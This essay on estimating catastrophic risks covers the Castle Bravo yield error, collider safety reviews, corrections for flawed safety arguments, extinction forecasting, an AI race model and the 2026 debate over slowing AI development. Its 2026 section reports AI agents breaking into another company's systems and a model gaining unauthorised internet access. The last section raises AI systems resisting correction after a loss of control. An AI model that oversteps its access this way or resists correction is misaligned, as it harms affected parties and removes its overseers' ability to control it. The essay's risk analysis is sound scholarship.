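The same weapons laboratory at Los Alamos miscalculated the yield of the Castle Bravo bomb. Its designers expected 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history for the US Defense Department, estimates that the fallout overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation.

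The usual explanation, which Bostrom also gives, is that the designers overlooked the contribution of lithium-7, the more common form of lithium. This seemed plausible because physicists knew little about lithium-7 before the test. In March 1954 a published estimate put its tendency to produce tritium, a fusion fuel, at about a seventh of the modern value, and by July Los Alamos had raised the estimate more than sixfold. But *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) calls the explanation false. Modern simulations at Los Alamos, where Bates and Chadwick work, show that lithium-7 added little to the yield, and colleagues at Livermore got similar results with their own programs. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers misjudged how the bomb's materials behaved under extreme pressure, but think the real reason may never be known.

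The two calculations differ in how much error they could tolerate. The designers of Castle Bravo needed an accurate yield, and an error by a factor of 2.5 caused an accident. The physicists who studied atmospheric ignition only had to show that energy losses exceeded gains. An error of the same size could have eliminated their narrowest margin of 1.6, but that margin already included pessimistic assumptions and applied only to bombs nobody could build. A safety argument is more convincing if it would still hold after an error as large as those its authors have made elsewhere.

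### Colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999 public concern about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, raised a similar question. RHIC would smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that the collisions might create a black hole, and others that they might trigger "vacuum decay", in which empty space drops to a lower energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches.

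Reviewers gave most attention to strange matter, a hypothetical substance that contains a type of quark not found in ordinary nuclei. A small clump of it, or "strangelet", might absorb nearby nuclei and grow until it consumed the Earth. This could happen only if strange matter were stable, if clumps could carry a negative charge, and if the collider could produce them. The clump would then have to survive being slowed down and fuse with ordinary nuclei. Kent reports that physicists generally found the theoretical case against the first three conditions convincing, but that the last two would be plausible if the first three held.

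The reviewers also had evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been striking the Moon and other bodies for billions of years, many with more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions were dangerous, the Moon should no longer exist. Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Piet Hut had used this argument against vacuum decay in 1983.

The comparison with cosmic rays hitting the Moon is weaker for strangelets, because any strangelet produced there would fly off at high speed and might break up before it could do harm. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge slowly enough to survive. Arnon Dar and two colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets produced there, and new stars would eventually absorb them and explode. The team calculated from the number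 of exploding stars observed that ten years of running RHIC had less than a 1 in 50 million chance of destroying the Earth.

That figure is an upper limit, but Dar's group treated it as proof of safety and wrote that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. If the true risk were as high as their limit, running it for that long would have a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth. Brookhaven's own reviewers made a similar mistake when they said that limits as high as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed such remarks and relied on the theoretical arguments. Their refined limits ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 billion, depending on the assumptions. Kent complained that the laboratory neither sought new authorisation nor publicised the change.

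Kent's main objection was that nobody had decided how small the risk needed to be. With six billion people alive, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone equates to 120 deaths on average, and a 1 in 100,000 chance equates to 60,000. He calculated that matching the strictness of existing policy on radiation hazards would mean keeping the risk of catastrophe below about 1 in a million billion per year, even ignoring future generations. His benchmark is debatable, since governments tolerate much larger risks elsewhere. But he was right that the physicists running an experiment should not set the acceptable limit after seeing the results of their own safety review.

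### When the safety argument may be wrong

Even a valid upper limit assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. P(X|¬A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, and P(¬A) is the chance that it is flawed.

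Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Readers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

The table shows what happens with other figures.

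| Reported risk | Chance of a flaw | Chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10^40 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 500 million |

The correction hardly changes the estimate of a large risk, but it determines the estimate of a tiny one. The third row uses a figure from a talk by the physicist Michelangelo Mangano about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, or LHC, near Geneva. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists have never published odds for such a disaster, but that Mangano mentioned odds of less than 1 in 10^40. Reducing the reported risk from one in a billion to that figure barely changes the total.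 Making a flaw less likely, as in the last row, reduces the total far more.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often scientific arguments contain serious mistakes. A study of a large medical database suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, although they know that a mistake could kill a patient. Physicists checking whether a collider is safe have more time and are probably better at arithmetic, but their calculations are much harder.

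An argument can fail because its background theory is wrong, its model leaves out something important, or its calculations contain a mistake. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which produces heat inside the planet. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. As an invented example, suppose a theory has a 99.9 per cent chance of being adequate, the model has a 99 per cent chance of being adequate if the theory is, and the calculations have a 99.5 per cent chance of being correct. The whole argument then has about a 98.4 per cent chance of being sound.

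Ord and colleagues used Castle Bravo as an example of a faulty model and attributed the error to lithium-7. That explanation now appears to be wrong, but the failed prediction still supports their argument, as does the mistaken explanation, which experts repeated for decades.

The strangelet review for RHIC had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent. After RHIC had been running for five years, Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark identified a flaw in the review's reasoning about what we can learn from our own survival.

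### How much should the correction count?

If the reported risk is one in a billion, a flawed argument may have overstated it, but the true figure has far more room to be higher than lower. One objection to the method is that it would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out.

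They also apply the method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that we should accept reported risks at face value. The risk in the example would then be about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the reported figure.

The weakest part of the method is estimating the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, because there is usually no way to measure it. If a safety argument is flawed, we are left with roughly the probability we would have assigned without it, which need not be high. For the ignition of the atmosphere, that probability should be very small, since engineers found it extremely hard to start a large fusion reaction even on purpose. For strangelets, suppose each of Kent's first three conditions had a 1 in 10 chance of holding, given the ones before it. The chance of all three holding would then be 1 in 1,000. But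 if reviewers have already used doubts about these conditions in their safety argument, they cannot count the same doubts again when estimating the chance of catastrophe if that argument is flawed.

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC, using an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths. To stay within it, with 6.5 billion people alive, the total risk had to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it would be overconfident to assume such a low figure without further argument, and concluded that the existing safety report should not settle the question. This shows that the safety case was incomplete, but it gives no reason to think the LHC was dangerous.

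The best remedy is another argument that does not depend on the first. Mangano and Steven Giddings provided several for the LHC. They argued that several physical theories imply any black hole would decay at once. If that was wrong, a stable black hole would probably keep its electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones that stopped inside the Earth, and the Earth has survived. If that was wrong too, the black hole would either take longer to consume the Earth than the Earth would naturally last, or grow so fast that black holes made by cosmic rays should have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. These arguments are not fully independent, because they share some physics and came from the same two people, but together they are much stronger than any one of them.

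### What a clean record proves

Another way to put an upper limit on a risk is to count the years without an accident. About 80 years have passed since 1945 without a nuclear war. If the yearly rate *r* is constant, the chance of 80 years without one is e^(−80r), which falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 3/80, or 3.75 per cent a year. Statisticians can therefore reject any higher rate with 95 per cent confidence. For other periods, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of years. For 37 years this gives 8 per cent, the limit that Barrett and colleagues found when they checked their model of inadvertent war.

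The 3.75 per cent limit is an upper bound on the yearly risk, not an estimate of it. The record is just as consistent with a risk of one in a million, and even a rate of 1 per cent a year would produce 80 years without an accident about 45 per cent of the time. To rule out a rate above 0.1 per cent a year with the same confidence, we would need about 3,000 years without an accident.

An estimate requires an assumption about which yearly probabilities were plausible beforehand. If every probability from zero to one was equally likely, 80 years without an accident give an average of 1 in 82, or about 1.2 per cent a year. Another standard starting assumption, which gives more weight to very low and very high probabilities, halves this to about 0.6 per cent. With no accidents to count, the starting assumption has a large effect on the estimate.

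The calculation also treats every year as equally dangerous, although the risk of nuclear war was surely higher in October 1962 than in most other months. A record of smaller events can provide more evidence. If a model predicts one disaster a century and ten serious near misses a year, investigators can check the second prediction within a few years. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of test when a theory also predicts smaller, more common disasters. It can't be used for collider disasters, because nobody expects a strangelet to consume only a small part of the Earth.

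### Nobody is left to record an extinction

A clean record may also mislead us because some accidents would leave nobody to record them. Suppose a million planets have intelligent life, and each has a 99 per cent chance of destruction. About 10,000 survive, and the inhabitants of each find that their planet has never been destroyed, just as they would if all million planets were safe.

Tegmark and Bostrom saw this flaw in the argument from cosmic rays, so they looked instead at when the Earth formed. If natural catastrophes often destroyed planets, most surviving observers should live early in the history of the universe, before a catastrophe had reached them. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such catastrophes are rare. Combining this with earlier work on collisions in nature, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues point out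 that this limit depends on a complex model of when planets form and on contested reasoning about what an observer should expect to see.

*Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, argues that the record of past disasters leads us to underestimate the risk of those most likely to have wiped us out, because we could not have observed a history in which they did. The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), arguing that our inability to observe such histories does not bias our estimates as survivorship bias does.

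Suppose we start out thinking that a world with no risk of extinction and a world with a 5 per cent yearly risk are equally likely. In the dangerous world, humanity has only a 1.7 per cent chance of surviving 80 years. If we treat our survival over that period as ordinary evidence, the probability that we live in the dangerous world falls to about 1.6 per cent. If we ignore our survival because we could not have observed anything else, the probability stays at 50 per cent.

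Treating survival as evidence about the risk seems more reasonable than ignoring it. A prisoner who survives a firing squad has good reason to suspect that the soldiers missed on purpose, even though he could not have noticed his own death. Similarly, people alive in 1945 could have predicted whether they would survive and then waited to find out. The argument is harder to settle when it compares universes with different numbers of observers, because it then depends on whether we should expect to find ourselves in a universe with more observers.

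In practice, the problem only affects catastrophes that leave no observers. Most nuclear wars would leave some survivors, so the absence of one since 1945 is evidence about how likely one is. Astronomers can watch a distant star explode without being harmed. Vacuum decay is the hardest case because it would arrive at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming.

### Asking people to forecast extinction

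When researchers can neither calculate a risk nor count past events, they often ask people to estimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in the XPT, a tournament on threats to humanity that ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier contests. They first forecast individually, then discussed most of the questions in teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their forecasts.

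The organisers could not reward accurate forecasts about 2100, so they asked participants to predict what others would say and gave prizes for persuasive arguments. They counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained, and defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The expert forecasts for each specific cause come from specialists in that cause.

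| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction caused by engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |

Experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of 100 in their estimates for engineered pathogens, and months of discussion did little to narrow their disagreement about extinction. Experts know more about the mechanisms, but people who already worry about a danger may be more likely to specialise in it. Superforecasters have better forecasting records, but mostly on questions that resolved within a year or two.

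The way researchers ask the question can matter even more. In a related survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent among people who answered in percentages, and about 1 in 15 million among others who gave odds after seeing examples of rare events. Few people have practice distinguishing such small probabilities.

The institute checked some of the short-run forecasts in 2025. It found little difference in overall accuracy between the two groups, so the results give no clear reason to trust one over the other about 2100. Both had underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and the experts 8.6 per cent, that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025. This is a reason to doubt forecasts that relied on slow progress, although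 a forecaster who underestimated how fast AI would learn mathematics could still be right that it is unlikely to kill everyone.

### Can AI forecasters do better?

AI systems can answer thousands of forecasting questions cheaply, which makes their accuracy easier to measure. ForecastBench, a test that the institute also runs, uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. It grades forecasts by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

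In October 2025, the institute gave superforecasters a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model it had tested, 0.101 (lower is better). It projected that models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026, give or take about a year. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in a Metaculus forecasting contest, ahead of most of the several hundred people who took part.

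A forecaster's track record is good evidence of skill on near-term questions, but it shows very little about skill on rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1 in 1,000 chance, another gives it 1 in a million, and it does not happen. Their Brier scores differ by only about one in a million, far less than the difference luck can make on a single ordinary question. We would need thousands of similar questions to find out which forecaster is right, and because there is only one humanity, we can't get them for existential catastrophes.

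Forecasters also improve mainly through feedback, which extinctions cannot provide. Some skills probably carry over, such as starting from past frequencies and breaking a question into steps. AI forecasters could help by estimating the early steps, such as whether a particular laboratory will be built or a treaty will lapse. Their estimates of extinction itself are harder to interpret, because models learn from human writing and may repeat published figures. If a model's estimate matched Ord's, for example, the match would not be independent support for either.

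### Whether to use such numbers at all

Some critics think this whole approach is mistaken. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to simple models that treat existential risk as a list of separate threats, and to decisions based on multiplying probabilities by the value of outcomes. They think both have drawn the field away from better methods in climate science and disaster research. A list with one percentage for each threat can leave out how one disaster makes another worse. For example, a pandemic could leave a country unable to maintain its nuclear warning systems.

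Cremer and Kemp also argue that moral views affect what researchers count as a risk. Under Bostrom's definition, a society that lived well for a billion years without advanced technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe, because it never reached its potential. Many people would disagree. Two researchers could therefore agree about everything that might happen and still give different figures for existential risk. They want researchers to state such assumptions openly, study extinction separately from the ethics of extinction, and involve a much wider range of people in deciding which risks are acceptable.

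This criticism applies more to Ord's total of 1 in 6 than to the XPT's extinction figures, because the number of people alive does not depend on anyone's idea of human potential. The objection about separate threats applies to both and is a reason to model how threats interact, which could also be done with probabilities.

The usual defence of such estimates is that people have to act anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986. The engineers had no large set of trials to draw on either. The paper argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities based on expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice.

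That defence is convincing, but it justifies less precision than a published percentage suggests. Suppose a safety measure would remove a threat to all eight billion people alive, and the money it costs could save 1,000 lives elsewhere. Counting only people alive today, the measure is worth its cost if the threat has more than a 1 in 8 million chance of killing everyone. A government only has to judge whether the risk is above that threshold. The XPT medians for AI, 0.38 and 3 per cent, are both so far above it that the measure would be worthwhile even if it removed only a thousandth of the risk. For a collider, Kent's strict limit and the weakest of the published bounds fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so the quality of the safety argument could decide whether the measure is worthwhile.

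The same arithmetic can make a very unlikely threat seem urgent if someone claims that enough lives are at stake. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that the problem does not apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. But this argument relies on the kind of expert estimate that Cremer and Kemp distrust, and it would not help with a collider. Kent's proposal is more useful in that case. Kent suggests agreeing on an acceptable risk limit well before the experiment, then having experts with no stake in it judge whether the evidence meets that limit.

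## Is a risk knowingly run for the sake of competition still an accident?

Kent's proposal to agree on a risk limit in advance works only if everyone who could run the experiment accepts the limit. If one laboratory stops because the danger is too great, a rival may go ahead. Competitors can therefore end up running a risk that they all understand and would rather avoid. A resulting disaster would still be an accident in the ordinary sense, because nobody intended it, but a more careful calculation would not have prevented it.

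### Bad luck and bad incentives

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and a technology cannot be uninvented. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at policing individuals and at cooperating with one another. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Because the hypothesis doesn't specify when this point will come, a long run of safe inventions could not refute it.

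One kind of black ball, which he calls Type-0, has a hidden danger that causes devastation even though people have checked the technology with ordinary care. Another, Type-2a, gives powerful actors an incentive to do something that could devastate civilisation. For example, if the side that fired nuclear missiles first would escape almost unharmed, fear of the other side could drive even a peaceful government to attack.

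A variation on the first atomic test shows how the two can be confused. The real calculations indicated that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom imagines that they had given a 1 per cent chance of ignition, and that settling the matter would have taken another ten years. The scientists would presumably have wanted all of humanity to wait, but they would also have feared that Germany was building a bomb and that Hitler would not stop for a 1 per cent risk, so they might have gone ahead. Although nobody would have wanted the atmosphere to ignite, the case is Type-2a because rivalry would have given the scientists a reason to accept the danger.

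For this reason, his definition of Type-0 reserves the word "inadvertent" for disasters that come from bad luck and not from a failure to coordinate. The people involved must have been willing to go ahead even if they could rely on everyone else to wait, because they wrongly believed that it would do more good than harm. The scientists in the example already knew the odds. Like the makers of CFCs after 1974, they needed a way to restrain their rivals as well as themselves.

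Fear of a rival is a stronger argument for going ahead in this example than in many others, because either every such bomb would ignite the atmosphere or none would. Suppose there was a 30 per cent chance that Germany would test a bomb during the ten years. Waiting would then have cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.3 per cent. If Germany was certain to test one, waiting would not have reduced the risk at all. The argument is weaker where the danger depends on how carefully each developer works, because a developer that holds back then removes a risk that its rival's project would not have created.

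The fear can also be exaggerated. According to Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, Hitler may have become less enthusiastic about the bomb after the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway reaction. Many of the American project's scientists had justified their work by the German threat, but they continued after Germany surrendered, and the test took place two months later.

### Ignorance, negligence and recklessness

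Accidents can result from innocent ignorance, negligence or recklessness. Midgley was innocently ignorant of the danger of CFCs when his team developed them, because even a careful person in his position would have missed it. A negligent person overlooks a danger that a careful person would have noticed, and a reckless person knowingly takes a serious risk without a good enough reason.

The scientists in Bostrom's example were neither ignorant nor negligent. Whether they were reckless depends on how good their reason was for taking the risk. Suppose they thought a German monopoly on the bomb would be a tenth as bad as the end of all life. Accepting a 1 per cent risk of ending all life would then make sense only if doing so made such a monopoly at least 10 percentage points less likely. Even then, they would have been taking the risk on behalf of billions of people who had no say in it.

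The machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2023) argued in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that calling an AI catastrophe an "accident" makes an obvious risk sound unpredictable and so excuses developers who should have known better. Several people disagreed in the comments. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing. Steven Byrnes gave the example of a driver who shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and accidentally drives into a shop.

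Shah and Byrnes are right about ordinary usage, in which an accident can be somebody's fault. Krueger's other worry is harder to dismiss. He thinks people who hear the word "accident" will conclude that developers simply need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives to be less careful.

### Structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) had already made a similar argument in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts who sort dangers into accidents and misuse tend to look only at the last step before the harm, where an engineer made a mistake or a criminal abused a tool. They may then miss structural risks, which come from the situation in which people make their choices. After an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the slide.

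Their clearest example is a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared it would be oversensitive and make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. A better vision system would not have removed either pressure.

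A technology can also create a structural risk while working exactly as its designers intended. On one interpretation of the First World War, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so this example is weaker than the Uber crash.

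Structural explanations can suggest that nobody in particular did anything wrong, a weakness Shah also raised. Uber's engineers worked under pressure, but they still chose to switch off the brake. One way to judge how much the structure mattered is to imagine more cautious people in the same jobs. If their managers would have replaced them or a competitor would have taken the same risk, blaming individuals will not prevent the next accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend shared rules for such cases, but these require agreed limits, ways to monitor compliance and credible penalties.

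Under Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' classification, a race between a few companies is an accident risk with the incentives of a commons risk, because each company gains by adding to a danger that everyone shares.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models these incentives mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

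A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, *e* and µ are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and there is never a disaster. But if one lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent. Its chance of winning without a disaster is 0.595 × 0.9, or about 53.6 per cent, which is better than 50. The other team has the same incentive, and both keep cutting until further cuts no longer pay. With *n* teams, that happens at

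s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. In this example *s* is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Each team's chance of building a successful AI has fallen from 50 to 25 per cent. The cuts have not even changed who wins, because both teams made the same ones and the more capable team still finishes first.

The table shows the chance of disaster for other cases, all with µ = 1.

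| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Greater enmity between rivals raises the danger here. More rivals usually raise it too, but they can reduce it if capability matters much more than taking risks and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five. Only weak teams cut their precautions in that situation, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

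More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that development was safest when no team knew any team's capability, including its own. A team that discovers it is weak has a reason to take more risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can see how close its nearest rival is, and its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, *e*. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2. They acknowledged that secrecy could make it harder for teams to trust one another and reach an agreement. They suggested joint projects and common aims to reduce hostility and the number of rivals.

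They did not work out what happens if one team promises complete safety, but we can calculate it from their rules. In the first example, if the other team keeps its safety at 0.5, that team wins seven times out of eight and the chance of disaster falls only from 50 to 44 per cent. If it believes the promise and responds in its own interest, it raises its safety to about 0.82, because it no longer has to cut safety as much to stay competitive. The chance of disaster then falls to 12 per cent, and the team that made the promise succeeds a third of the time, up from a quarter. With five teams the promise would achieve less, because the other four would still be racing one another.

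These percentages illustrate incentives and do not predict the risk from AI. In the model, there is a single race with one winner, all teams are equally hostile to each other, and they all judge the risks correctly. It leaves out governments, as well as customers and employees who might prefer a safer company. In reality, several companies release powerful systems one after another, and they can learn from each other's failures.

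### AI developers in 2026

The behaviour of AI companies in 2026 supports parts of the model. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the model, when capabilities are public, the leading team likewise takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. Dropping the pledge reduced safety little if rivals were ignoring it, but more if they might have responded to it.

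In late July, more than 1,100 people signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that had circulated among staff at leading AI companies. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to The AI Daily Brief, the letter warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It also argued that competitive pressure prevented any company or country from slowing down alone. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the companies therefore wanted neutral, government-backed rules with a way to verify compliance.

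The letter provides unusually direct evidence that competition affects the speed of development. Its signatories know about the danger and say that coordination would help them reduce it. A catastrophe caused by excessive speed would therefore not be inadvertent in Bostrom's sense, even if no company had wanted it.

Some companies have slowed down without waiting for an agreement. OpenAI paused model training in July after its agents broke into another company's systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. OpenAI paused again in September after a model gained unauthorised internet access, and said that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing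 human control?*.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Second, democratic governments and companies would coordinate on safety standards and speed. Third, governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had. He argued that an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace on the day the essay appeared.

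On 30 November Anthropic went further and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also adopted a 14-day wait before using a newly trained frontier model for research on improving later ones. Amodei wants a law that would initially set this wait at 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. Companies could raise these limits as their safeguards improved.

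These decisions show that a company can slow down alone, at least briefly, but not that it could do so for long. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

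*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also gives a reason to doubt the model's assumption that safety only slows a company down. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". This is his own account of his company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible. He acknowledges that a leading company can influence others more strongly but also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

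Embedded evaluators could make promises of restraint more credible. The risk from shared information in the model does not apply if they check safety practices without telling each company how capable its rivals are. But the blogger thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

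### The case against slowing down

A slowdown would delay any benefits of AI. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If faster progress would prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, a one-year delay would result in six million more deaths. Even counting only the eight billion people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. That is a small reduction, but someone who doubts that the extra year would make AI any safer could reasonably reject the delay.

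Another objection is that less careful developers would take the lead. Amodei considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Thezvi replies that the United States has a large enough lead over China to take precautions, and has other ways to restrain China. How strong the objection is therefore depends on how long the pause lasts, since a lead of several months could cover a delay of six weeks but not one of several years.

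Critics also suspect the companies' motives. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that safety rules could shut out competitors, especially those that release their models openly. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports a similar accusation by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. It also cites the economist Alex Tabarrok's reply that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas the public is watching this debate closely. Jensen Huang, who opposes a slowdown, also has a financial interest, because his company, Nvidia, sells the chips used to train AI. Motives therefore cannot settle the question. Much depends on which companies the rules would cover, a threshold Amodei has left to regulators.

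A voluntary agreement may also be illegal, because competitors who agree to limit their output can break antitrust law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that fear of breaking it could deter companies from cooperating on safety even when cooperation would clearly help. Lawfare quotes a leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same, but that is of little use if the companies cannot lawfully arrange it. A law binding all the companies would avoid the problem within one country, but not between countries.

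Amodei also has reasons for rejecting a halt that do not depend on rivals. He thinks AI will bring great benefits and that people can build it safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant developer joined it. If he would, Anthropic is continuing because of competition, and a verifiable agreement could remove the risk. If he would not, safety would depend on whether he is right about the technology.

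## Is losing control of an AI system an accident?

Amodei's view that people can build powerful AI safely assumes that developers will remain in control of it. Hardly any company would want a system it could not steer, so a developer who lost control would usually do so by mistake. This would still be an unusual accident, because the system might then resist correction.

### What counts as losing control

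The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "loss of control" only for severe cases, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". Under this definition, a company that needs an afternoon to shut down a runaway program has not lost control of it, although most people would say it had.

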